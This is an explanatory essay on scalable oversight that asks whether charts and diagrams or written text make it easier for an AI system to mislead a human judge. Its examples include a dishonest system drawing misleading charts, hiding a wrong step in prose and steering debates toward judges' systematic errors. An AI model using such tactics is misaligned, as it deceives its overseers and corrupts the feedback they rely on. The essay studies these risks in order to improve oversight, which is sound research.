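# Are visual arguments from AI systems more or less exploitable than textual ones for human judges?

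## What the question asks and how exploitability is measured

An AI system can argue for its answer in text or in visuals such as charts, diagrams, marked-up images and maps of a chain of reasoning. A human judge, who may know far less about the subject than the system does, must then accept or reject the answer. The more exploitable form of argument is the one that makes it easier for the system to persuade the judge to accept a wrong answer.

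A hospital manager might ask an AI system whether text-message reminders have cut missed appointments. They have not. The share of missed appointments fell from 12.4 to 12.1 per cent after the reminders began, but it fell just as much at clinics that sent no reminders. If the system defends the answer "yes" anyway, it could write a paragraph saying that the rate has fallen from 12.4 to 12.1 per cent, so the reminders are working. Or it could draw the two rates as bars on an axis that starts at 12 per cent, which makes the first bar four times as tall as the second. Both versions give true figures and leave out the other clinics. A manager who reads the paragraph can see how small the change is, but may not think to ask what happened elsewhere. A manager who looks at the chart sees what looks like a large drop, although a careful reader could correct that impression from the numbers on the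 axis. Either version might plausibly mislead more managers, and only a test of both would show which one does.

### Judges who know less than the system

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, attribute much of the recent progress in AI to tasks that a computer can mark, such as code with test cases or mathematics with checkable proofs. Many tasks can't be marked this way, and their example is an AI agent that carries out a social science research project. The agent might calculate hundreds of statistics for different subgroups and then write up the most surprising one, and even an expert would struggle to notice this from the finished paper. *Cognitive Science*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, gives a simpler example, in which people rate a model's code although they cannot tell from reading it whether it will run. Developers use such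 ratings to train the model, so a judge who accepts a bad answer also rewards the model for the argument that persuaded them. Researchers call the problem of supervising AI systems on tasks that are hard for people to judge scalable oversight. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, use the term "judge hacking" for when a system learns to exploit the judge's prior beliefs and biases.

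In the simplest arrangement, the judge sees one answer and one argument for it, then accepts or rejects the answer. In consultancy, a single system argues for an answer, unopposed, and responds to the judge's questions. Experimenters usually assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) instead used open consultancy, in which the system chooses which answer to defend. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two systems argue for opposing answers and the judge picks a winner. The hope is that lies are harder to defend than to refute, because the opponent gains by pointing out the flaw. In the hospital case, an opponent could redraw the bars from zero or bring up the other clinics. A consultant has no reason to do either. When Carro and colleagues tried consultancy in text, it raised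 people's confidence but not their accuracy.

### Five kinds of visual argument

A visual argument is a chart, diagram, marked-up image or drawn layout that a system offers as a reason to accept a claim, with or without a caption. A textual argument gives its reasons in sentences or formulas. Visual arguments differ a good deal among themselves:

- A chart of data turns numbers into lengths, positions or colours. The hospital bars are an example, and their cut-off axis is a design distortion, meaning a drawing choice that misleads readers although the plotted data are true.
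- A diagram in a proof carries part of the inference. Someone draws a circle for whales inside a circle for mammals, and that circle inside one for animals with lungs, and then reads off that all whales have lungs.
- Reasoning drawn as a graph or a path shows which claims rest on which. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, drew their argument for the safety of a hypothetical AI system in this way, with blue ovals for claims, green parallelograms for the arguments that link them, purple boxes for evidence and red ovals for possible objections.
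- Marks laid over an image direct the judge to a region. A system that finds pneumonia in a chest X-ray may colour the patch of lung that weighed most in its output, which gives a heat map.
- An illustrative picture shows the subject of a claim and adds no evidence, like a photograph of a flooded street beside the claim that a river now floods more often.

Different kinds of visual argument can have flaws in different places. The hospital chart's flaw is in its scale, while the photograph contains nothing to check. Buhl and colleagues left evidence boxes blank in their diagram because they had no evidence yet, and a reader can spot those gaps faster than the same gaps in twenty pages of prose. A deceptive system, however, would write something in the boxes. A result about one kind of visual argument therefore does not carry over to the others without further argument.

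### Persuading the judge and exploiting the judge

Suppose a judge sees 100 answers, 50 right and 50 wrong, each with an argument in form A. The judge accepts 45 of the right answers and 20 of the wrong ones. On a comparable set with arguments in form B, the judge accepts 40 right answers and 10 wrong ones. Form A is more persuasive, because the judge accepts 65 answers with A and 50 with B. The false acceptance rate, the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, is 40 per cent with A and 20 per cent with B, so a system that argues only for wrong answers succeeds twice as often with A.

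Exploitability is how much a system that chooses its arguments can use a given form of argument to raise the judge's false acceptance rate. The increase is measured from the rate when the judge sees no argument. If the judge accepts 15 per cent of wrong answers with no argument, 40 per cent with form A and 20 per cent with form B, then form A adds 25 points and form B adds 5. These figures describe arguments that were not selected for persuasiveness, so a system that presents only its most convincing drafts could raise the rate further with either form.

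Average accuracy is a poor measure of exploitability. It counts both the right answers that the judge accepts and the wrong ones that the judge rejects, so form A scores 75 per cent (45 plus 30) and form B scores 80 per cent (40 plus 40). That five-point gap is small, given that lies succeed twice as often with form A. The gap also depends on how often the system is right. If the system is right 90 times in 100 and the judge's habits stay the same, the judge accepts 81 right answers and rejects 6 wrong ones with form A, for an accuracy of 87 per cent. With form B, the judge accepts 72 and rejects 8, for 80 per cent. Form A now scores higher, although the judge is still twice as likely to accept a lie with it. The two forms tie when the system is right two-thirds of the time, and above that point the more exploitable form has the higher accuracy.

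In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) take the same idea to its extreme with an invented procedure called OpenTrust, in which the system picks an answer and the judge always believes it. The language model they tried, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, chose the correct side more than 90 per cent of the time on a sample of school mathematics problems, so a judge who believed everything would appear very accurate while providing no oversight. They propose to measure what a system gains by arguing for the truth. If the judge gives a truthful system's answer a probability of 0.8 and a lying system's answer a probability of 0.6, the agent score difference is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29. For their own experiments they prefer a squared-error version, which reduces to twice the gap between the two probabilities. If acceptance rates stand in for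 probabilities, that gap is 0.5 for form A and 0.6 for form B, whatever the mix of right and wrong answers.

A low false acceptance rate can also mislead. Suppose a form C makes the judge suspicious of everything, so that the judge accepts only 30 of the 50 right answers and 5 of the 50 wrong ones. C seems the safest of the three forms because the judge accepts only 10 per cent of wrong answers. Explaining this result requires separating discrimination, which is how well a judge tells right answers from wrong ones, from how readily the judge accepts answers in general. Signal detection theory, which *Can we trust the judge* proposes as a way to model human judges in debates, separates the two. In this model, each argument has a score for how convincing the judge finds it. Arguments for right answers score higher on average than arguments for wrong ones, with some overlap, and the judge accepts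 any argument that scores above a threshold. Discrimination, usually written d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations, and a higher threshold means a more cautious judge.

| | Form A | Form B | Form C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, of 50 | 45 | 40 | 30 |
| Wrong answers accepted, of 50 | 20 | 10 | 5 |
| Accuracy | 75% | 80% | 75% |
| False acceptance rate | 40% | 20% | 10% |
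| Discrimination (d′) | 1.53 | 1.68 | 1.53 |

If the scores follow normal curves of equal width, judges can tell right answers from wrong ones exactly as well with form A as with form C. Form C only raises the judge's threshold for accepting an answer, so the judge rejects 15 more right answers. Under the same assumption, a judge who used form A with a threshold that treats both kinds of error alike would accept about 22 per cent of the wrong answers and 78 per cent of the right ones, which is very close to the result for form B. Most of form B's apparent safety could therefore come from caution, which a judge can also apply to text.

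Something like this seems to have happened in an experiment by Recchia and colleagues. They gave 192 people two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, a constructed language. Each participant could chat with a language model whose own first guess was right on three of their four questions. Half of the participants first read arguments, written by the model, for both possible answers. Those arguments produced no significant gain in overall accuracy. An exploratory analysis found that they did help on the questions where the model's guess was wrong, but these were only a quarter of the total, so the benefit didn't show in the average. The arguments therefore reduced over-reliance, or following AI advice when it is wrong. It is much less clear whether they improved discrimination. People who had read both sides moved less towards the model's guess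 in general, and the study found no sign that they had become more selective about when to move. The experiment compared text with text, but one on pictures could produce the same pattern and lead readers to the same overstatement.

One remedy is to use each form of argument as often for the correct answer as for the wrong one. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan et al., 2026) did this with four rhetorical tricks, including jargon and sheer length. Its 369 participants read debates about detective stories with known culprits, in which each trick sometimes favoured the accuser of the real culprit and sometimes the accuser of an innocent suspect. This design separates a trick's effect on the judge from the merits of the case. The tricks shifted judges by 8.6 percentage points towards whichever side used them. A fair test of charts against paragraphs needs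 the same balance.

It also needs to report both how often judges accept false claims and how often they reject true ones. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) gives a guarantee that bounds both error rates for a person who checks a single model's answer. In its example, an organiser tests the claim that a conference schedule has no conflicts by checking its requirements at random. With 100 requirements and one conflict, a single check has a 1 per cent chance of finding the conflict, so the organiser will want many checks. But people misread entries, so every extra check gives a sound schedule another chance to fail. An organiser who makes a mistake in one check out of 20, and who rejects at the first failure, would pass a perfect schedule through ten checks only about 60 per cent of the time.

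### Errors that a debater can steer towards

Rates like these treat the judge's mistakes as if they fell at random across cases. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute worry about mistakes that a system can seek out. Buhl and colleagues compare debate with an imaginary procedure, far too large to run in practice, that lays out every possible argument and counterargument as a branching tree and has a human judge the end of every branch. A real debate follows only one branch, but if the debaters are good, it should reach the verdict that the whole tree would have given. That verdict is useful only if the whole tree gives the true answer even though some of the human judgments in it are wrong. They argue that random errors should average out over training, but that systematic errors, such as those on claims that play on a bias or an emotion, will not.

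To handle this, the institute assumes that people answer at most a small fraction ε of questions wrongly, but that nobody knows which ones. A debate rule can then allow for the worst case. One system, Alice, argues that a statement is true, and the other, Bob, argues that it is false. Bob may overwrite the human answers to any questions he likes, up to a fraction ε of the total. If both play perfectly, with no limit on their computing power, Alice wins only when some argument for her statement succeeds no matter which answers Bob overwrites.

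Some arguments hold up even if the judge makes several errors. In an example from Li and colleagues, a claim counts as justified if most of the relevant published papers are sound and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers. If 66 support the claim, the judge can be wrong about any 16 of them and a majority will still support it. If only 50 do, one error overturns the verdict. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) applies the same condition to a visual task. A procedure asks about many random, sparse views of an image of a digit and goes by the majority, so a few misread views cannot change the outcome.

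The fraction of wrong human answers, ε, can be measured on the questions people ordinarily meet or on the questions trained debaters put to them, and the results can be very different. Suppose people misread 2 in every 100 everyday charts, and those 2 share some unusual distortion. Measured on everyday charts, ε is 0.02 and looks harmless. But a debater that has learned to win can draw only charts with that distortion, and the judge will then be wrong about nearly all of them. The same applies to sentences if people reliably misread some kind of ambiguous wording. Debate can still work with a limited share of wrong human answers, but not when the debaters can steer the judge towards those answers. When comparing pictures with words, the average rate at which people misread either form therefore matters less than how easily a system can find the cases they misread and fill the debate with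 them.

Developers can see how trained debaters steer the debate, because a record of their moves shows which questions reach the judge. Establishing whether the judge answers those questions correctly is harder. Buhl and colleagues suggest measuring human error in fields such as mathematics, where answers can be checked against the truth, but they concede that the results may not hold in other fields. They also suggest letting debaters block questions on which they expect people to be biased. In the hospital case, Bob could block the cut-off axis before the manager saw it, as long as Bob recognised that it would mislead.

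## Three answers and the reasons given for them

One answer is that pictures are easier to exploit, because a picture can leave an impression without committing its maker to a claim. Another is that text is easier to exploit, because sentences can be vague and can scatter the facts a judge needs. A third is that the form matters little, and that judges are protected when they can use what the system shows to check its answer. Most of the people who gave these reasons were not thinking about AI systems. The case against pictures comes largely from philosophers who disagreed over whether a poster can be an argument, and the case against text largely from researchers who studied how people reason with diagrams. Applying their reasons to a system that tries to deceive its judge requires a further inference, which is stronger for some of the reasons than for others.

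### Pictures and the claims they leave unstated

In his 1996 essay *Can Pictures Be Arguments?*, David Fleming answered that they cannot. For him, an argument is a claim with support, made by someone who knows that others may disagree. Champagne and Pietarinen quote his two main objections in *Why Images Cannot be Arguments, But Moving Ones Might* (2019): nobody can reliably tell which part of a picture is the position and which is the evidence, and nobody can refute a picture without using words. Fleming also warned that calling pictures arguments lets people believe they have made a case when they have only shown something. *The Power And Perceived Truthfulness Of Visual Arguments* (1998) quotes this warning in order to dispute it. Fleming added that if anyone objects to the position in a picture, its maker can deny having taken one.

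An AI system could use that denial. Suppose it answers the hospital manager with only the two bars and no words. The manager concludes that the reminders work, and later learns that clinics without reminders improved just as much. The system can truthfully reply that the chart shows only two rates, not what caused them. If it had written "so the reminders are working", an opponent could have quoted the sentence and challenged its causal claim.

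Johnson (2003), in *Why “Visual Arguments” aren’t Arguments*, tried to identify the claim made by a real picture, a University of Amsterdam poster that shows the university's three chief administrators, all men, in front of its main entrance. The philosopher Leo Groarke had read it as an argument that the university needs more women. Johnson listed five other conclusions that would fit, including that the university needs more women professors and that it recognises it has a problem. Some people he showed the poster to took it as a warning to women to stay away. He also noticed that Groarke's version looks weak in words, since it is hard to see how the need for more women follows from the sex of three administrators, yet the poster has force. A judge can therefore be moved by the poster but find little to assess after writing its argument down.

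Champagne and Pietarinen illustrate the point with an advertisement for kitchen gloves, in which an odd item has replaced one glass in a matching set. The advertiser wants viewers to think that gloves with a better grip would have saved the set. But a viewer could equally decide not to buy the gloves because they have already broken a glass, and nothing in the picture would prove that viewer wrong. Champagne and Pietarinen argue that a picture that leaves out its conclusion must at least support that conclusion and not the opposite one. If the picture includes its conclusion, viewers need a way to tell it apart from the premises. They think a diagram could meet both demands if someone alters it step by step according to fixed rules and adds the conclusion last.

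Birdsell and Groarke (1996), in *Toward a theory of visual argument*, reply that context often settles what a picture means, and that sentences depend on context too. Their example is a US government poster of a fish hooked on a cigarette, with the words "don't you get hooked!" The words alone could be about alcohol or other drugs, but the picture shows that they are about smoking. Birdsell and Groarke would doubt the ability to read pictures of anyone who denied that the poster took a position on cigarettes, much as they would doubt the English of someone who missed the same point in a sentence.

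Blair's *The Rhetoric of Visual Arguments* adds the example of a cartoon that David Low drew before the Second World War. An Englishman sits reading in a lawn chair beneath a precarious heap of boulders. The lowest boulder is labeled "Czecho", and those above it stand for Romania, Poland, the French alliances and Anglo-French security. A rope runs from the lowest boulder out of the frame, ready for someone to pull. The caption reads "What's Czechoslovakia to me, anyway!" Low's point, that if Czechoslovakia falls then Britain's own security will fall too, would have been obvious to readers at the time.

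These examples are good evidence that a picture can help make a definite claim, but weaker evidence that it can do so alone, because the poster has a slogan and the cartoon has a caption and a label on every boulder. Blair himself grants that vagueness affects words less than pictures. But text can also avoid commitment. "Missed appointments have fallen since the reminders began" is true and invites the same conclusion as the bars, and a system can say, if challenged, that it was only describing the order of events. Deniability is therefore possible in text too, although it takes a little more work than in pictures.

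Consultancy and debate also remove part of Fleming's difficulty, because the AI system has already stated its answer in words and human judges don't have to guess what the picture is meant to support. A picture can still leave out the step from what it shows to that answer. The manager knows that the bars are there to support "yes", but has to supply the assumption that nothing else lowered the rate. Aristotle used the term "enthymeme" for an argument that leaves the audience to supply a premise, and Blair thinks that visual arguments are typically of this kind. He describes a television advertisement from Lyndon Johnson's 1964 presidential campaign in which a small girl counts the petals she picks off a daisy, a man's voice takes over with a military countdown, and a nuclear bomb explodes. The advertisement never mentions Johnson's opponent, Barry Goldwater, but viewers supplied his name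 and the thought that he might start a nuclear war on a whim. Blair calls the advertisement both brilliant and an indefensible slur.

How much of this applies to an AI system's picture depends on how many words and numbers the picture contains. Johnson recalls a colleague who sometimes laid out his argument as a tree diagram, and counts such an argument as verbal because the statements in the tree make the argument. A map of an AI system's reasoning with a sentence in every box would be verbal for the same reason. A bar chart with a labelled axis also contains definite claims, since each bar gives a value that can be right or wrong. Fleming's complaint applies most strongly to illustrative pictures, such as the photograph of a flooded street, and the posters and paintings in this dispute mostly resemble those.

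*Image, Evidence, Argument* (2010) proposes using pictures to verify or refute claims without treating them as arguments themselves, which avoids much of the trouble. In 2005, for example, a paper in *Science* announced that the ivory-billed woodpecker, whose last accepted sighting was in 1944, had survived. Its main evidence was a blurred video in which a woodpecker is visible for four seconds. The paper stated its premises in sentences, one of which was that the bird had white feathers on the trailing edge of its wings, where the similar pileated woodpecker has black ones. Readers could check each premise against the video, and an opponent could attack every claim that rested on it. Judges could likewise refuse any picture from an AI system that does not come with the sentence it is supposed to verify. But this account assumes that a video records what was in front of the camera, and a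 judge cannot assume that about an image that an AI system generated.

### Impressions that come before scrutiny

Even a picture with a clear claim might be dangerous if the judge reacts to it before examining it. Blair defends visual arguments but supplies much of the case for this worry. He says a verbal appeal to feeling can fail because the speaker lacks skill, or because the audience refuses to imagine the scene or tries and cannot. A picture leaves the audience nothing to imagine, so only the maker's lack of skill can make the appeal fail. Adults respond to small children and puppies on a screen whether they want to or not, and Blair thinks it takes a conscious effort to counter the response. He adds that a picture has no room for objection and reply. If he is right, a manager who sees the bars has an impression of a large drop before reading the axis, and has to work to undo it.

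Blair rests this mostly on advertising, where a company wants customers to feel something and may not care what they believe. He cites a Pepsi commercial that showed only twin boys and some puppies playing on a lawn, and concedes that its connection with Pepsi is unclear. A judge can similarly enjoy an image and still reject the answer it accompanies. Kisielius and Sternthal (1984), in *Detecting and explaining vividness effects in attitudinal judgments*, note that some experiments had found that vividness increased persuasion, while others found that it undermined persuasion or had no effect. They argue that the effect depends on how favourable the available information is. A vivid picture might therefore remind a judge of the flaws in a weak case.

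### The cost of searching through sentences

The case that text is easier to exploit starts with how much work the reader has to do. Larkin and Simon (1987), in *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words*, compared diagrams with lists of sentences that contain the same information. They call two representations informationally equivalent if a reader could infer everything in each from the other. The two are also computationally equivalent if any conclusion that is quick and easy to draw from one is just as quick and easy to draw from the other. A diagram and a list can therefore hold the same information but take very different amounts of effort to use. Each item in a list is next to only the items before and after it, while in a diagram several items can share one place and each can have any number of neighbours.

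In their first example, two weights balance each other, and the problem is to find how heavy weight 2 is compared with weight 1. Weight 1 hangs from the left end of a rope that runs over pulley A, and the right end helps hold up weight 2. Pulley A hangs from the left end of a second rope, which runs over pulley B, under pulley C and up to the ceiling. Pulley B hangs from the ceiling. Weight 2 hangs from pulley C as well as from the first rope. The ropes and pulleys weigh nothing and there is no friction. Many readers will want to draw the arrangement, and Larkin and Simon report that everyone they watched did so.

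The solution needs only three rules from physics. A rope has the same tension on both sides of a pulley, a rope that holds up a pulley carries the sum of the tensions on the pulley's two sides, and a weight equals the total tension in the ropes that hold it up. Starting with weight 1 as 1 unit, the answer takes seven steps.

| Step | Conclusion | Items searched in the list |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only the left side of the first rope holds up weight 1, so its tension is 1 | 25 |
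| 2 | The right side of the first rope, past pulley A, also has tension 1 | 7 |
| 3 | The second rope holds up pulley A, so its tension is 1 + 1 = 2 | 20 |
| 4 | Past pulley B, the second rope still has tension 2 | 19 |
| 5 | Past pulley C, the second rope still has tension 2 | 14 |
| 6 | The link between pulley C and weight 2 carries 2 + 2 = 4 | 22 |
| 7 | The first rope (1) and pulley C (4) hold up weight 2, so it is 5 units | 31 |

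The last column shows how many items an imaginary reader would look at while reading a formal list of the facts in order, for a total of 138. A reader of the diagram makes the same seven inferences but follows the ropes from place to place. This reader never has more than two places to go next, and the occasional false start fails immediately.

The first and last steps in the list take the most work, because both require checking that something is absent. Before concluding that weight 2 is 1 + 4, a careful reader has to make sure that no third rope holds it up, which means going through all 31 items on the list by then. A dishonest system could exploit this to defend the wrong answer 4. It could describe the ropes accurately, work through the first six steps correctly, and then write that weight 2 hangs from pulley C and must therefore be 4 units. To catch the error, the judge would have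 to remember that the first rope, last mentioned several steps earlier, also ends at weight 2. In an accurate drawing, the judge could see two lines meet at that weight. Larkin and Simon's account explains why such an omission is harder to catch in text, though they were not writing about deception.

Larkin and Simon think that diagrams save even more effort in recognition than in search. A drawing of a line crossing two parallel lines shows all eight angles, which a written description may never mention, and Larkin and Simon treat whatever the eye picks out as taking almost no effort to recognize. Diagrams also help with things that have no shape, such as supply and demand. An economist who draws these as crossing curves can show the effect of a tax of a few dollars per item by moving the supply curve up by that amount. The reader sees that the price at the new crossing point is higher,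 but by less than the tax.

Larkin and Simon also give the best reply to those who use their work to argue against text. They write that nothing guarantees that a given diagram puts the right things together, or that the conclusions it makes easy are useful. The hospital chart puts two rates side by side and leaves out the other clinics, so the easy conclusion is that the drop was large. When the system making the argument also chooses the drawing, easy perceptual inference can mislead the judge as well as help. Their analysis supports the narrower claim that an honest system can make a right answer easier to confirm by drawing it well. This might help judges tell right answers from wrong ones, but only if wrong answers don't gain as much from drawings made to mislead.

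A diagram also helps only a reader who knows how to use it. Larkin and Simon compare this to chess, where an expert sees an open file, a clear line of squares across the board, while a beginner sees separate empty squares. They suspect that physics students who refuse to draw diagrams lack the rules for inferring anything from them. A judge who knows much less than the system may be in the same position. The count of 138 is also for an imaginary reader who searches in a fixed way, while real readers can skim, take notes or make a sketch. Scaife and Rogers, in *External Cognition*, quote a complaint that many studies show pictures helping people to understand a text but nobody has a clear idea how. They say the complaint applies equally to learning and problem-solving with graphics in general.

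### Vagueness in words and in drawings

Keith Stenning and Jon Oberlander have a similar preference for diagrams, but for a different reason. They argue that drawing forces people to be specific. *Implementing Logics in Diagrams* (Stenning and Oberlander, 1992) borrows an example from the eighteenth-century philosopher Bishop Berkeley. The word "triangle" covers equilateral, isosceles and irregular triangles, but anyone who draws a triangle has to draw one of the three. In the strictest kind of drawing system, each diagram fits exactly one possible situation. Most real systems are looser, because conventions such as shading allow one diagram to cover several situations. But such a system may not have a single diagram for every set of situations that a person might want to leave open. *A Cognitive Theory of Graphical and Linguistic Reasoning* (Stenning and Oberlander, 1995) proposes that graphics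 are easier to process because of this limit on abstraction.

The sentence "At least one of our three clinics has improved" is true in seven situations, since any one clinic, any two or all three might have improved. A plain chart with one bar for each clinic's change has to show which of the seven holds. An AI system could use the sentence to avoid saying which clinics improved, and a judge who asked for the chart would learn more. Stenning and Oberlander's thesis concerns ease of processing. They don't extend it to resistance to deception, but doing so gives it some bearing on exploitability.

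They find pictures very definite and Fleming finds them too indefinite, but both can be right, because a picture can show something clearly without making clear what follows from it. The Amsterdam poster clearly shows three men standing in front of a door, but what anyone should conclude from it is very uncertain. Asking an AI system for a chart can therefore make the data less vague while leaving the inference as vague as before. A judge who wants both to be clear also needs a sentence that states the inference.

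Specificity also has drawbacks. Stenning and Oberlander warn that graphics can seriously hinder reasoning when a task needs an abstraction that the drawing system cannot express. An AI system that lacks data on which clinic improved would have to guess to draw the bars, and the judge could mistake the guess for data. A designer can also make a graphic vague. One bar for the average of the three clinics hides which of them improved, and an unlabelled arrow between two boxes might mean that one causes, supports or merely precedes the other.

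Some of the case against text is more about the language models that now write it than about text itself. A language model can easily produce pages of fluent prose, and a judge may take fluency for competence. Liu and colleagues' finding that tricks such as jargon and length can sway judges gives this worry some support. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023), a review of research on AI advice, adds to that support by citing evidence that the mere presence of an explanation can increase people's trust, whatever its quality. But the studies in that review used highlighted words, charts of influential factors and heat maps as well as written reasons, so explanations in any form may have this effect. If the problem is that polish is easy to produce, banning text would not solve it, because language models can write the code for a polished chart almost as easily as they can write a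 paragraph.

### Whether the judge can check the answer

Fok and Weld use the same research to argue for the third answer. To explain why explanations of AI advice so seldom help people make better decisions, they propose that an explanation helps only to the extent that it lets a person check whether the AI's recommendation is correct. The explanation does not have to describe how the system reached its answer.

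Fok and Weld illustrate this with a maze. An AI system has to say whether any path leads from the entrance to the exit. If it only answers "yes", a person must either trust it or solve the maze unaided. If it also highlights a path, the person can trace it and see whether it passes through a wall. They compare the path to a certificate in computer science, which is a solution that is hard to find but easy to check. A classic example is colouring the dots in a network with three colours so that no two linked dots share a colour. With 20 dots there are about 3.5 billion ways to assign the colours, but a person can check a finished colouring by looking at each link once. Psychologists have found something similar in groups working on mathematical puzzles, where a member with the right answer can win the others over by demonstrating it.

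Most explanations of AI advice don't let people check whether the advice is right. A system that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend may list the factors that weighed most in its prediction, and one that classifies a review as positive may highlight the words that influenced it. People become more confident in the prediction if the explanation seems sensible, and if it doesn't, they can often explain away the difference from what they expected.

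In support, Fok and Weld tabulate 29 results, one for each task in each study, and look for cases in which a person and an AI system together did better than either did alone. They judged that in 24 of the results the explanation did not let people verify the answer, and none of these clearly shows that an explanation made the pair do better than either alone. In three of the 24 the pair did do better, but it also did so when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. In the other five results, the explanation allowed verification and the pair outperformed both partners. Four of these five successes used written reasons, as did some of the failures. The fifth used a highlighted path through a maze, and the failures also include heat maps over photographs.

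Each form appears on both sides of the table, which is some evidence that form is not decisive. It is not a test of that claim, because the studies differed in their tasks, participants and AI systems. Fok and Weld also decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were public, which makes a neat division easier to find. Their measure is the accuracy of the final decision, which can hide how often people accept wrong answers.

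The obvious reply is that the medium itself may determine how hard an answer is to check. Suppose the system describes its path through the maze in words: forward two squares, left, forward three, right, and so on for forty turns. This is the same path as the highlighted line, but a person following the words has to keep track of their position at every turn, and one mistake makes every later position wrong. Cheng (2002) cites work in which changing a problem's representation, but not its formal structure, made it more than ten times harder. Larkin and Simon's account of search explains how this can happen. For other questions, words are easier to check. If an AI system says that a contract allows a tenant to leave early, quoting the clause in full settles more than any diagram of the contract could. Similarly, Fok and Weld give an example in which a passage from a trusted source is enough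 to confirm the answer to a factual question.

Checkability is also a limited defence. A highlighted path can prove that a maze has a solution, but no single line can prove that it has none, as Fok and Weld acknowledge. A system that falsely answers "no" therefore gives the judge nothing to check. A system can also give the judge something easy to verify instead of what they need to verify. If it redraws the hospital bars on an axis that starts at zero, the manager can confirm every number and still not know whether the reminders caused the fall. Some researchers also suspect that people often do not engage with explanations at all. If so, a judge who could check an answer in ten seconds may accept it without looking.

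Fok and Weld themselves maintain that most tasks do not allow easy verification, whatever explanation the system gives. Developers most need human judges for these tasks, since a computer can often mark the rest. A judge then has to form an opinion from partial checks, so the differences between pictures and words matter again.

### The facts in dispute

Part of the disagreement is about what the word "argument" means, which no experiment will settle, but the rest is factual. Johnson expects people to take different claims from the same picture, while Birdsell and Groarke expect context to make their interpretations converge. An experimenter could ask judges to write down what a picture shows and what follows from it, then compare their answers with those of judges who had read a paragraph instead. The result would also matter for debate, because an opponent can hardly rebut a picture if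 each judge takes a different claim from it.

First impressions are a concern mainly if they survive closer reading. If managers still overestimate the drop after reading the axis, labels offer little protection against design distortions. But there is much less reason to worry if they correct themselves as readily as they would after a misleading sentence. A separate question is whether an illustrative photograph that adds no evidence makes people more willing to accept the claim beside it.

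The case for preferring diagrams to text assumes that the conclusions people read off a diagram generally follow from the facts in it, which philosophers of mathematics also dispute. This must also hold when a dishonest system chooses the diagram. Fok and Weld's position more specifically predicts that if a chart and a paragraph let judges check an answer equally well and with equal effort, judges should accept wrong answers equally often with both. Any remaining gap would mean that the form itself affects how often judges accept wrong answers.

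None of these authors measured what happens when a system can produce thousands of charts and paragraphs and keep the ones that win approval.

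## When a conclusion read off a diagram is valid

Larkin and Simon explained why some conclusions are easy to read off a diagram, but those conclusions can be false. In the late nineteenth century, mathematicians found that some claims that looked obvious in drawings were wrong, and many stopped trusting pictures. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemology of Visual Thinking in Mathematics* (2015) quotes Bertrand Russell's 1901 remark that the best books have no figures at all. Logicians have since worked out which uses of a diagram are safe, and some of these uses meet the same standard as a symbolic proof. A judge who knows these results can tell which conclusions to accept from a diagram alone and which need further support.

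### Rules that make a diagram sound

A set of inference rules is sound if it never leads from true premises to a false conclusion. To prove this for diagrams, a logician has to specify which drawings are allowed, give every mark a meaning, list the changes a reasoner may make, and show that each change preserves truth. Sun-Joo Shin did this for Venn diagrams in a Stanford thesis, *Valid Reasoning and Visual Representation* (1991). In Shin's system, a circle stands for a set. Shading means that a region is empty, an x means that it has at least one member, and a line between two x's means that at least one of those regions has a member. A blank region does not indicate whether it has members.

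Suppose an AI system argues that some clinics improved without reminders. Its premises are that no rural clinic sent reminders and that some rural clinics improved. The system draws three overlapping circles, for rural clinics, clinics that sent reminders and clinics that improved, and shades the overlap between "rural" and "reminders" to show that it contains no clinics. The second premise puts a clinic in the overlap between "rural" and "improved", but the "reminders" circle cuts that overlap in two, so the system draws an x in each part and joins them with a line. One x is in the shaded region, so the system may erase it. The other is inside "improved" and outside "reminders", which represents the conclusion.

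Erasing the x is safe because a clinic that is in one of two places must be in the second if the first is empty. Shin proved that every rule is safe in this sense, so a judge can check a proof by comparing each change with the list of rules. The rules are also complete, meaning they can derive every conclusion that follows from the premises and that the diagrams can express. Shin's extended version, Venn-II, is only as expressive as the part of logic that deals with properties of single things, so its users can state that some clinics are rural, but not that every rural clinic outperformed some urban one.

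The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Diagrams* (2001) credits Jon Barwise and John Etchemendy as the first logicians to study diagrammatic proof. They concluded that there is "no principled distinction" between inference systems that use text and those that use diagrams. On their view, to reason validly is to reliably extract information from information one already has. Since maps and graphs carry information too, the only good reason to exclude them from proofs would be that they are unreliable, and proving that a diagram system is sound removes that reason. A string of sentences in a formal language also proves nothing until someone has defined the symbols and shown that the rules are sound, which counts against the philosopher Neil Tennant's 1986 claim that a proof consists only of sentences.

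This guarantee is of little use to a judge who doesn't know the rules. Leonhard Euler's eighteenth-century circles, in which a circle A inside a circle B means "all A are B", need almost no explanation, but they cannot express much. Charles Peirce added o's, x's and connecting lines to Venn's diagrams to express more, but conceded that the result was very complex. Shin's version restores some of the clarity, though a newcomer still has to learn what a line between two x's means. Most diagrams an AI system is likely to offer, such as boxes joined by arrows, follow no fixed rules, so nobody can prove anything about their soundness.

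### Free rides and details that nobody asserted

The nested circles for whales, mammals and animals with lungs show that whales have lungs as soon as someone has drawn the two premises. Barwise and Atsushi Shimojima called this a free ride. A reader who has the same premises as sentences must still derive the conclusion. The free ride is valid because containment between circles obeys the same law as inclusion between sets. Shimojima proposed that, in general, how much people can infer from a form of representation depends largely on how the constraints on its marks match those on the things they represent.

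Such constraints can also help a judge notice contradictions. Suppose a system's long report claims that every clinic that sent reminders improved and that every clinic that improved had hired staff. Ten pages later, it claims that no clinic that sent reminders had hired staff. If at least one clinic sent reminders, these claims cannot all be true, but a reader might not notice. Anyone who tries to draw them as Euler circles will notice, because the "reminders" circle would have to lie both inside the "hired staff" circle and entirely outside it.

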